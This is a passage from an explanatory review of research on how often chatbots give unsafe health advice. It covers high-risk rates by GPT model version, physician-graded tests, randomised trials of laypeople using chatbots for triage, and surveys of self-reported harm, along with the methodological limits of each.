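One would expect the high-risk rate to fall as ChatGPT improved, but it rose. Among conversations that a single model had handled, the rate went up from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries:

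| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The smaller "mini" models did worse than the full ones. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1, but its figures for some countries are based on as few as 30 conversations.

This probably reflects more than the models themselves. Newer models handled later conversations, and people may bring more serious problems to a chatbot once they trust it. The order of the models stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for topic and country. It also held among the 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health: 19.0% of their conversations with GPT-5 were high-risk, compared with 27.8% with GPT-5.1. That comparison removes differences between people, but the same person can still ask harder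 questions later.

Conversation length is another problem. The researchers suggest that newer models may keep people talking for longer, and a longer conversation gets a worse score even if no single reply is any worse. The adjustments they describe don't include the number of replies. The researchers also suggest that newer models refuse less. A refusal can't contain a wrong dose, so a model that helps more people could also produce more high-risk answers. They conclude only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded, which is about as much as the data can support.

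#### How far to trust the 22%

The donors were mostly young, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly men. All of them agreed to share their chat histories for pay. People with embarrassing or frightening illnesses may have been less willing to take part, in which case the true rate would be higher. On the other hand, the donors are active users, who may have more long conversations than most people do.

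The judge's accuracy is the larger worry. In the close reading, the researcher found a concrete fault in each of the 128 flagged conversations, but faults are easier to find once a conversation has a high-risk label, and the study doesn't report any grading by physicians. (The 128 came from a sample of 400, or 32%. A simple random sample would have contained about 90, so this one probably leaned towards riskier conversations.) The researchers argue that if the judge missed dangerous replies, the true rate is higher. But false alarms would make it lower, and because most conversations are safe, even a modest rate of false alarms could account for much of the 22%.

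Still, this is the only one of these studies in which real people received the answers. Conversations about symptoms and existing conditions were rated high-risk about four times as often as those about general health information, and that held in all four countries. This difference is more trustworthy than the overall rate, since a judge that is too strict should be too strict on every topic.

### What answers leave out

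ChatGPT failed to send the user to a professional or to stress the urgency in 44% of the conversations the researcher read closely. Wu and colleagues give the most detailed account of such omissions, although they tested advice to physicians. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in their benchmark, even though leaving out an action counted as a severe error only if all three physicians who rated it gave it the highest rating.

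Many of the omissions, severe or not, involved counselling and follow-up, such as telling the patient which signs mean they should come back. A doctor may fill in those steps from habit but a patient at home can't, so the same omission is probably more dangerous in a consumer chatbot. However, the cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, so the severe-harm figures of 2.9% to 24.6% aren't estimates of u for ordinary users. Wu and colleagues also warn against reading them as real-world event rates.

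The LLM judge in this study was better validated than the one that graded the donated conversations. Wu and colleagues compared its decisions with 1,410 made by physicians, and it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

Choosing a better chatbot may not help much with omissions. When physicians in Draelos's study graded answers to everyday questions, they found false or outdated content more than three times as often in Llama's answers as in Claude's. But the share of answers missing important information was similar for every chatbot, at 18% to 22%. In Wu and colleagues' test, general-purpose models scored higher when explicitly asked for complete recommendations, which suggests that they often omit steps they could have supplied.

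### Models from 2026

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested more recent models. In July 2026 they put 150 patient questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. Before any answers were collected, a panel of clinicians wrote down what a good answer to each question should contain and which errors could plausibly hurt someone. Two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

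| Model | Major safety errors | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 3.3% | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.0% | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 22% |

A third of the questions described emergencies, a much larger share than in real life. If only 5% did, ChatGPT-5.5's overall under-triage rate would be a little over 3% instead of 4.7%, but the rate for people having an emergency would still be 8%.

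The researchers also asked every question again several days later. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers 94.0% of the time, and Grok 4.1 did so 84.7% of the time. So even if a chatbot gave a friend good advice about a wheeze, it may answer the same question differently next week.

Chatbot health advice has probably become safer, but the size of the improvement is unknown. ChatGPT-5.5's 3.3% is well below GPT-4o's 13.5% in late 2024, even though the newer model faced many more emergencies. But the 3.3% counts only "major safety errors", a stricter threshold than the one behind the 13.5%, which counts any element that "could harm" someone.

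Smaller tests of recent models had similar results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* found something inaccurate or misleading in eight of 44 answers about a wrist injury, but no answer met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. However, if 3% of such answers were potentially harmful, a sample of 44 would still contain none about a quarter of the time. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found that six models chose the right level of care in 89% of cases and generally recognised emergencies. Half of the cases were emergencies, though, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

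### Why the rates differ

Comparisons within a single study roughly show how much each choice matters, because most other things stay the same. Moving the threshold changes the rate about fourfold, both for Claude's answers to everyday questions (5.0% versus 21.6%) and for the donated conversations (about 5% versus 22%). Questions about symptoms and conditions produce about four times as many high-risk conversations as questions about general information. Counting users instead of conversations multiplies the rate by about 2.5, and giving the judge the user's history multiplies it by about 1.5. The choice of chatbot made a threefold difference in the July 2026 test and an eightfold difference in Wu and colleagues' cases.

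Two fourfold differences multiply to a sixteenfold difference, which is enough to raise the rate from 3% to nearly 50% without any change in the chatbot. The low figures have similar explanations. In the UK trial, under 1% of participants would have received potentially harmful advice, but many of the conversations were about careers and relationships rather than health.

Tests graded by physicians are the best guide to how often a single chatbot answer is unsafe when someone asks what to do about their health. They put the unsafe share at roughly 3% to 13%, with the better recent models near the bottom of that range. A whole conversation about a person's own symptoms or illness is riskier because it contains more answers and harder questions. The size of that added risk will remain uncertain until physicians grade a sample of real conversations.

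| Study | Source of questions | Unit | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiller and colleagues, from BMJ Group and HealthDay | Researchers, to provoke errors | Answer | Could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 49.6% |
| Same | Same | Answer | "Highly" problematic | 19.6% |
| Draelos and colleagues | Common web searches for advice | Answer | Below a specialist's standard | 21.6%–43.2% |
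| Same | Same | Answer | Could harm someone who acted on it | 5.0%–13.5% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Clinicians' vignettes of two emergencies | Response | Less urgent care than needed | 52% |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Real ChatGPT users in four countries | Conversation | Worst reply scored 3 or lower out of 7 | 20.6%–26.3% |
| Same | Same | User with health conversations | At least one such conversation | 51.6%–61.7% |
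| Same, with the user's history | Users who had disclosed health details | Conversation | Worst reply scored 3 or lower for that user | 42.7%–51.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Doctors' questions to specialists | Case | Potential for severe harm | 2.9%–24.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Patient questions on lung problems, one third emergencies | Answer | Major safety error | 3.3%–10.0% |

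## Do people follow chatbot advice, and does it change how well they decide?

Most people who get advice from a chatbot say they follow it. In the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of the participants who had talked to GPT-4o about a personal problem reported two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. Users therefore probably act on many unsafe answers too. But the trial didn't measure f, the share of unsafe answers that people follow, because a filter removed those answers before anyone saw them.

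### What "following" covered

The researchers recruited UK adults in July 2025 through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay, and the sample broadly matched the census. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine kinds of conversation. Eight of these varied whether GPT-4o was instructed to stress safety, suggest concrete steps, and use the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up.

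In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. GPT-4o offers suggestions even in a chat about hobbies, and they are usually easy to try. The share was 16 percentage points higher, at 75.6%, among people who got advice about a real problem, but much of the advice they followed may still have been small, easy steps. The control group also used a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show what people would have done without one. Someone who saw a doctor after GPT-4o suggested it may have been about to book an appointment anyway.

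The trial found little sign that people were more careful when more was at stake. They followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and 62% of those with the most severe problems did what the chatbot suggested. People were also slightly more likely to follow advice that surprised them.

The measure of stakes misses some of the most dangerous advice, though. A language model rated each suggested action on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. Changing careers scores high on all three. Resting until tomorrow looks quick and easy to reverse, but it could kill someone having a heart attack.

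Giving GPT-4o personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect could be larger in everyday use, since a chatbot with months of stored conversations has far more information about its user. The instructions about safety and concrete steps made no reliable difference.

Following the advice did not make people lastingly better or worse off. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who had only discussed hobbies were also just as likely to get noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, with about 6% to 8% of participants doing so in each group. Without a control group, someone could have blamed the chatbot's advice for well over a hundred cases of worsening mental health.

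### How the harm screen worked

To build the filter, the researchers had clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors rate sample answers from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). These experts often disagreed, with agreement scores from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject (1 is perfect agreement). The researchers dropped the least consistent raters and the answers that raters disagreed on most, then trained a small language model on the remaining 6,274 examples.

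During the trial, this model checked every message before the participant could read it. If it flagged a message as harmful, GPT-4o had to write a new one. The researchers later read the flagged messages, and the trial's rate of 0.09% counts only those they judged potentially harmful.

In testing, the filter distinguished safe answers from harmful ones with 96% accuracy, but the test left out answers in the middle of the scale, which are the hardest to classify. The 0.09% figure excludes any harmful messages the filter missed, so the true rate could be higher. Because the experts agreed so poorly, another panel might have set a different threshold for harm.

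### Would people follow as much outside a trial?

All the figures on how many people followed the advice come from participants' own reports. People forget, and some will have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Each participant also had only one session, mostly about fairly minor issues, and no one was in crisis. But the figures could also be too low, because the researchers told participants to treat the advice with caution, which ChatGPT users at home may not do.

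*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) found a lower rate of following advice in a survey of 297 people on Prolific. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 48.4% had followed the advice, and only 19.4% had checked it against another source. With so few people, the true share who followed it could be anywhere from about 36% to 61%. The rate may be lower partly because people who looked something up have less reason to act than people who have just spent 20 minutes on one problem.

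Repeated use could change these habits. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Participants' views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed over the week, which a single session could not have shown. Repeated contact explained more of the change than personalisation did.

### Chatbots against people's usual sources

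Following advice harms people only if they would otherwise have decided better. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and agreed whether the right response to each was self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

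The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

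When tested alone with the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in under 44.2%.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, mentioned in the chat | Right level of care, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
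| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

#### Where the conversations failed

The models lost some accuracy because participants left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later. One participant given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

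Two participants described the brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in almost the same words: a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. (The second answer was unsafe even without the missing detail, because the same three symptoms can mean meningitis.)

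A doctor would have asked how the headache began. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that doctors have long relied on such questions because patients don't know which details matter. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of the chats, but in at least half of those chats, participants left it out of their final answer. A typical chat included about two possible conditions, and only 34.0% of the chatbots' suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

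Safety tests in which researchers give a chatbot a complete written case can miss these failures. A real patient may leave out the decisive symptom, and the chatbot can then give worse advice than it did in the test. Having another language model play the patient doesn't solve this. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and their scores on a scenario did not predict how well people did on it.

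#### Why the control group matters

People in the control group, who had a search engine, also did badly, so the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% isn't proof that chatbots lead people astray. Across all four groups, only 43.0% of the choices of care were right, and none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. The study assigned people to groups at random, so any difference between the groups can be attributed to the chatbot, but for choice of care there was little or no difference.

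In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, a GP who worked on the trial, says that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". The dark-room answer shows that she is right about some conversations. But most people who used other sources also chose the wrong care, so people would not necessarily have been safer without the chatbot.

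The control group did better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one (the share who did divided by the share who didn't) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, a little under half of the control group would have. On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off not using chatbots". The trial supports this for naming conditions, but chatbots made no clear difference to the choice of care, which has more influence on whether someone gets treated in time.

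The trial found "no clear difference", but with 600 responses per group, it could easily have missed a change of about five percentage points in either direction. Roughly 40 million US adults use AI to help decide whether to see a doctor, so a five-point change would mean a different decision for about two million of them.

The possible benefit was also limited, since copying the models' choice of care exactly would have raised participants' accuracy from 43% to 56%. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reports a similarly narrow gap in the studies it reviewed. Laypeople working alone chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time, while language models averaged 58% to 70%.

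The result also depends on what the chatbots were compared with. The NHS website is free and reliable, and a chatbot might do better by comparison in a country without anything like it. A control group without AI would also be harder to set up today, because many search engines now show AI summaries above their results. None of the participants was ill. They were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms, without the fear or pain that might make a person describe symptoms more fully or accept a reassuring answer too readily.

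### The same accuracy can hide a different risk

Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also failed to help in a trial where it had all the details. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 600 people in Germany read descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks about symptoms, and chose again. The researchers had typed in the cases, so participants couldn't leave out a symptom.

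With Ada, the share of correct choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT it barely moved, from 54.8% to 54.2%. But that average conceals two opposite changes:

| Correct choices, by type of case | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases for a doctor's appointment | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Cases for self-care | 16.3% | 8.1% |

ChatGPT made people more cautious. Of the 299 who read its advice, 39 chose more urgent care than before and 11 chose less urgent care. Their decisions improved in emergencies, but there were so few of these cases that the improvement could be chance. Their decisions got worse in self-care cases, and that decline was statistically significant. An unnecessary appointment wastes time and money, but it is much less dangerous than a missed emergency. If this pattern holds in real life, ChatGPT could reduce serious harm without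 making the average decision more accurate.

This may not hold for other models or ways of asking. In the Oxford trial, participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Those who used GPT-4o or Llama 3 tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance.

Kopka and colleagues also come closest to measuring f for bad advice. Of the 36 people who had made the right choice before reading incorrect advice from ChatGPT, 14 (39%) switched to a wrong one. This count leaves out people who were wrong from the start, which makes sense for a harm rate because bad advice that confirms a mistake doesn't change the decision. With only 36 people, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. Much of the incorrect advice was probably too cautious, so the 39% may not apply to falsely reassuring answers. People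 might resist those more, because they are afraid of missing something serious, or less, because they would rather not see a doctor.

### Can people tell bad medical advice from good?

If people could recognise bad answers, f would be much lower than the share of all advice that they follow. Experiments suggest that they mostly can't. The best known is *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024, later published in *NEJM AI*). The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on HealthTap, an online health service. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. Three groups of about 100 laypeople then read a mix of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate ones.

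Asked whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, the first group was right about half the time, no better than if they had tossed a coin. They were just as confident when they were wrong. The second group rated the answers without knowing where they came from:

| Type of answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Would follow it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
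| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Readers liked the inaccurate AI answers a little less than the accurate ones, but said they were nearly as willing to follow them. If people do what they say they would, inaccuracy alone hardly lowers f.

"Over-trust" may be too strong a word, though. The physicians who sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate knew that an AI had written them. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues found that physicians rated AI answers well below doctors' answers when they knew the source, but not when they didn't. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than their label. An answer also counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians rated its accuracy as only "maybe", which is much milder than judging it dangerous. And the doctors' answers on HealthTap were sometimes curt and full of typing errors, so they were easy to match.

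*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports similar results from a smaller experiment with newer chatbots. Five physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, urgency and potential harm between the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. Laypeople also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. But they trusted Gemini's answers more when those answers were more accurate.

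*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on skin conditions with help from a language model, without telling them that some of its answers were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but sometimes relied on the wrong answers despite their medical training. Patients have less medical knowledge to help them catch such mistakes.

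People do notice some warning signs. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and others in which few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when its reasons were poor. But a chatbot can give good-sounding reasons for a wrong answer. Omissions are probably harder to spot, because someone who doesn't know that a young baby's fever is an emergency has no reason to notice that the answer doesn't mention it.

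### Do the results hold for newer models?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are several generations old, and newer models answer medical questions more accurately. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tested 12 models on about 200 medical mistakes that experts had confirmed. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each got at least 39% of the cases right, while GPT-4o got at most 15%. GPT-5 scored this high even though the researchers built the test from mistakes that it and Gemini 2.5 Pro had made.

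Better medical knowledge would help chatbots choose the right level of care, which GPT-4o alone got right only 64.7% of the time. It would help less with naming conditions, where GPT-4o alone already scored 94.7% and the losses came during conversations with participants. Command R+ named conditions least often when tested alone but mentioned them most often in those conversations. The difference between models in the conversations is small enough to be chance, but it shows why a better test score doesn't guarantee better decisions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users will benefit.

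Some newer chatbots ask good questions, which might fix much of the problem. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a Google chatbot took medical histories from patients at a primary care clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they made corrections or additions in up to six. The study had no comparison group, and patients at home have no physician watching.

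Google has also run a much larger randomised study. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults on the Google Health app either a basic chatbot or one of two versions designed to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Users of the specialised versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. Safety was similarly high in all three groups. This is good evidence that how a chatbot runs a conversation matters. But every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse without one.

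As models become more accurate, users may see fewer errors and check answers less, so f could rise for the unsafe answers that remain. The harm rate would still fall if u fell faster than f rose, but by less than we would expect from testing the answers alone.

The closest thing to a repeat of the Oxford trial is a randomised trial in China, which Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It used written cases to test whether laypeople are better at working out what is wrong and where to seek care with an AI chatbot than with an ordinary internet search. The trial is complete, but its results have not yet appeared.

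## How many users say chatbot health advice harmed them?

In commercial surveys, between a fifth and a quarter of respondents say AI advice went wrong for them. Gallup, KFF and Pew recruit people at random, but they asked about skipped visits, follow-up care and helpfulness rather than injuries, so they have no comparable figure. The figures for harm therefore come from weaker samples, often in surveys whose sponsor gains from a startling result.

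Martin's survey, in which 25.18% of health users reported a "serious problem", appeared on Exploding Topics. Semrush, a marketing company, owns the site, which attracts readers when others repeat its numbers. Pearl.com has a more direct interest in the results of its own poll, in which 22% of respondents had followed medical advice from AI that later proved wrong (Ohio Society of CPAs, *Poll*, 2025). Pearl has human experts check AI answers (*Americans Are Ready to Sue AI*, 2025), so it benefits if people distrust unchecked ones. A comment on the poll quoted in FA Magazine (2025) calls relying on AI "a dangerous gamble".

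Two British surveys asked similar questions. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) is a press release from a price-comparison service, which gets publicity from such findings. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) comes from a university that sells no rival product. Gallup's partner, West Health, is a non-profit that campaigns for cheaper healthcare.

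| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | West Health and Gallup | 2,407 recent US users, random panel | In the past 30 days, did AI advice stop you seeing a provider "you otherwise would have seen"? | 14% |
| Same | Same | Recent US users | Has AI ever helped you catch a health issue earlier? | 22% |
| Same | Same | Recent US users | Has AI ever recommended something "you thought was unsafe"? | 11% |
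| KFF | KFF | 407 US users for physical health, random sample | Did you later follow up with a doctor or other provider? | 58% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | Pew | Health users among 3,488 US adults, random panel | How helpful is the information? | 47% extremely or very, 48% somewhat, 5% not |
| King's College London | The university | 866 UK health users, online panels | Have you ever decided against professional advice because of something a chatbot said? | 21% |
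| Uswitch | Uswitch | 837 UK users for any personal advice, online | Has a chatbot's advice ever "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem"? | 23% |
| Martin | Exploding Topics | 705 US health users | Did following AI health advice lead to a "serious problem"? | 25% |
| Ohio Society of CPAs | Pearl.com | US respondents | Have you followed AI medical advice that later proved wrong? | 22% |

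### Where the 14 million comes from

Gallup's estimate that 14 million adults skipped a visit is based on a larger group than the 25% of adults who said they had used AI for health. Taking 14% of that 25% would give about 9 million people.

West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* shows that 24% of all adults had asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese report that 59% of recent users had. If both are right, recent users make up about 41% of adults (24 ÷ 59), or 40% using the figures for physical symptoms (23 ÷ 58). There are then roughly 108 million recent users, and 14% of them is about 15 million, which matches Gallup's figure within rounding.

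West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports that 2,407 people answered the question, or 43% of the full sample, which fits too. Gallup apparently counted anyone who said yes to at least one of seven health topics as a recent user, and took the 25% from a more general question, which would have reminded people of fewer times they had used AI.

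The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes the 25% as use in the past 30 days, while Raynes and Maese describe it as use at any time. The 25% can't be the base for the 14% under either description, because then nearly every recent user would have asked about nutrition or exercise.

West Health's press release *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) also says that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". That is probably the share who answered no to the question about skipping a visit, which would include people who were well all month and had no reason to see a doctor.

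### What a skipped visit shows

Gallup asked about a provider the person would otherwise have seen, which makes its question better than most. A yes means the user thinks AI changed a decision about care. People who couldn't have seen anyone should answer no, although some may not have read the question that closely. Among recent users, 16% said they turned to AI because they couldn't get to a doctor or other provider.

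The time period is less clear. The question starts with "In the past 30 days" but then uses the phrase "ever been a time", so some people may have counted visits they skipped earlier. King's College London set no time limit and got 21%, not much higher than Gallup's 14% for a single month. Perhaps the same people skip visits repeatedly, or some of Gallup's respondents counted visits from well before the survey. The two countries also have very different health systems.

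A skipped visit is not necessarily harmful. In the German trial by Kopka and colleagues, people who read about cases that needed only self-care chose self-care just 16% of the time before seeing any advice. Many planned visits are probably unnecessary, and skipping one on a chatbot's advice saves time and often money. King's College London acknowledges that some of the conditions behind its 21% will have been too minor to need a doctor, with no way to know which.

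The amount of harm depends on how often skipping a visit made someone's health worse. If that happened to between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of Gallup's 14 million people, 14,000 to 140,000 people were harmed. Gallup could have narrowed this down by asking whether people later needed treatment for the same problem.

In the King's survey, 76% of health users also said a chatbot had at some point encouraged them to seek professional advice, though some of them would have sought it anyway. Gallup's 22% who caught a health issue earlier may include people whose chatbot persuaded them to see a doctor. Subtracting the 14% from the 22% would not give a net benefit, because the 22% covers all past use and the 14% covers one month.

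### Follow-up care and satisfaction

In KFF's survey, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. KFF didn't ask whether the others needed to. The 58% also includes anyone who could have been harmed by a delay, such as someone who watched a lump for three months on a chatbot's advice before having it examined.

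Young adults were the least likely to follow up. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had used it and not followed up, so nearly six in ten young users did not follow up. The chatbot may not be why, since 38% of those under 30 who used AI for health said a major reason for using it was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

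Most users are content with the answers. Only 5% of those in Pew's survey said the information was not too helpful or not at all helpful. KFF found that 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with answers about physical health, though only 19% were very satisfied. Satisfaction is weak evidence of safety, because an answer that wrongly tells someone not to worry can seem very helpful.

### Is one in four plausible?

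The "serious problem" figure is hard to reconcile with Gallup's survey. Anyone who had a serious problem after following AI advice would presumably call that advice unsafe, but only 11% of Gallup's recent users said AI had ever recommended something they thought was unsafe. Another 20% were unsure, according to West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*. The true figure could reach 25% only if most of those unsure users had a serious problem.

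The answer options may be part of the explanation. In Martin's survey, the shares reporting a serious problem, a minor problem, no real effect and a good outcome add up to about 100%, so people apparently had to pick one. Someone whom AI had helped ten times and harmed once would have had to choose which to report. A question that allows only one answer can't support Martin's conclusion that AI has harmed more people than it has helped. The survey also left people to decide what "serious" meant.

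Some detailed results look odd. More than 80% of those with a serious problem said they always check AI's sources, which implies that only about 20% of everyone else does. Martin suggests that bad experiences taught these people to be careful, but some respondents may have chosen the strongest answer to every question. The serious problems are also concentrated among people who had talked to AI about mental health or stress. Among other users, the figures imply a rate of about 12%, half the overall rate.

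Pearl's results are also hard to reconcile. In the same poll, 21% of respondents had made medical or veterinary decisions based on AI advice, slightly fewer than the 22% who had followed medical advice that proved wrong. The 21% may cover only the past six months, but even then the figures would imply that almost everyone who followed AI medical advice got bad advice. Wrong advice also often does no harm, as when someone tries a useless cold remedy.

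Uswitch's figure for health is lower. Of the 23% of advice users who reported a real problem, 24% said it was a health scare, which is about 5.5% of all advice users, or 46 people. Only 16% of UK adults had asked about physical health, so the share among people who asked about it could be as high as 15%. A health scare may also be only a fright, for example if a chatbot suggests that a harmless lump is cancer.

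Apart from the problem of cause and effect, the Canadian claim of a fivefold risk may depend on how the survey worded its question. CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026) reports that people who followed AI advice were five times more likely to say they had an adverse reaction or negative health effect "as a result". Unless the question was about online advice in general, a large gap was inevitable, because people who never followed AI advice can't be harmed by following it. Two months later, in CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds* (2026), the association's president described the finding as a fivefold risk of "reporting self-harm", which means something different.

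In another survey for the same association, 23% of Canadians said that following health advice from any online source had given them an adverse reaction or harmed their health, according to The Laker. That is close to the figures from Martin, Pearl and Uswitch, though the questions differ. Ordinary web pages may harm people as often as chatbots do, or about a quarter of respondents may say yes to this kind of question whatever the source of the advice.

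### Careless answers and rare events

Many online surveys use opt-in panels, whose members earn rewards for completing questionnaires. Some members click through as fast as they can. In a February 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share rounds to 0%, but 12% of respondents under 30 and 24% of respondents who claimed to be Hispanic said yes.

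Careless answers distort survey results most when the event is rare. Suppose 1,000 chatbot users take a survey, and bad advice has injured one of them (0.1%). If 30 others (3%) click yes without reading the question, the survey will count 31 people as injured, or 3.1%. If the true rate doubled, the result would rise only to 3.2%.

People who carelessly click no don't cancel this out, because there is only one true yes that could be lost. The same carelessness has little effect on results about common behaviour. If 30% of users had really asked about symptoms and 3% of respondents carelessly clicked yes, the result would rise to about 32%.

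The 3% is realistic. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, a Pew study by Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), found that 4% to 7% of opt-in respondents gave untruthful or illogical answers, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*. The study also found that these respondents can move approval ratings by several percentage points. Screening them out is difficult. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three methods and found that one of them, checking people against voter records, made the results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents.

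A rate of 0.1% would be hard to measure even with a random sample. If one person in 200 misread the question and wrongly said yes, false reports would outnumber true ones five to one.

Still, careless answers probably can't explain all of Martin's 25%. Unless the sample was far worse than the ones Pew studied, most of those people had something in mind when they reported a serious problem. It remains unclear how bad those problems were and whether AI caused them.

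Claims of benefit can be just as inflated. In Testing.com's *1 in 3 Americans say AI diagnosed a health problem*, a survey of 1,000 adults who had seen a provider in the past year, 30.3% said AI had identified a condition that their doctor missed or dismissed. In Gallup's survey, 22% of recent users, or about 9% of all adults, said they caught an issue earlier, even though the question was much broader.

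### Harm that users don't report

Self-reports can also undercount harm, especially harm from what an answer left out. In another KFF poll, most people who use social media and AI for health were confident they could tell true information from false. The experiment by Shekar and colleagues suggests this confidence is often misplaced.

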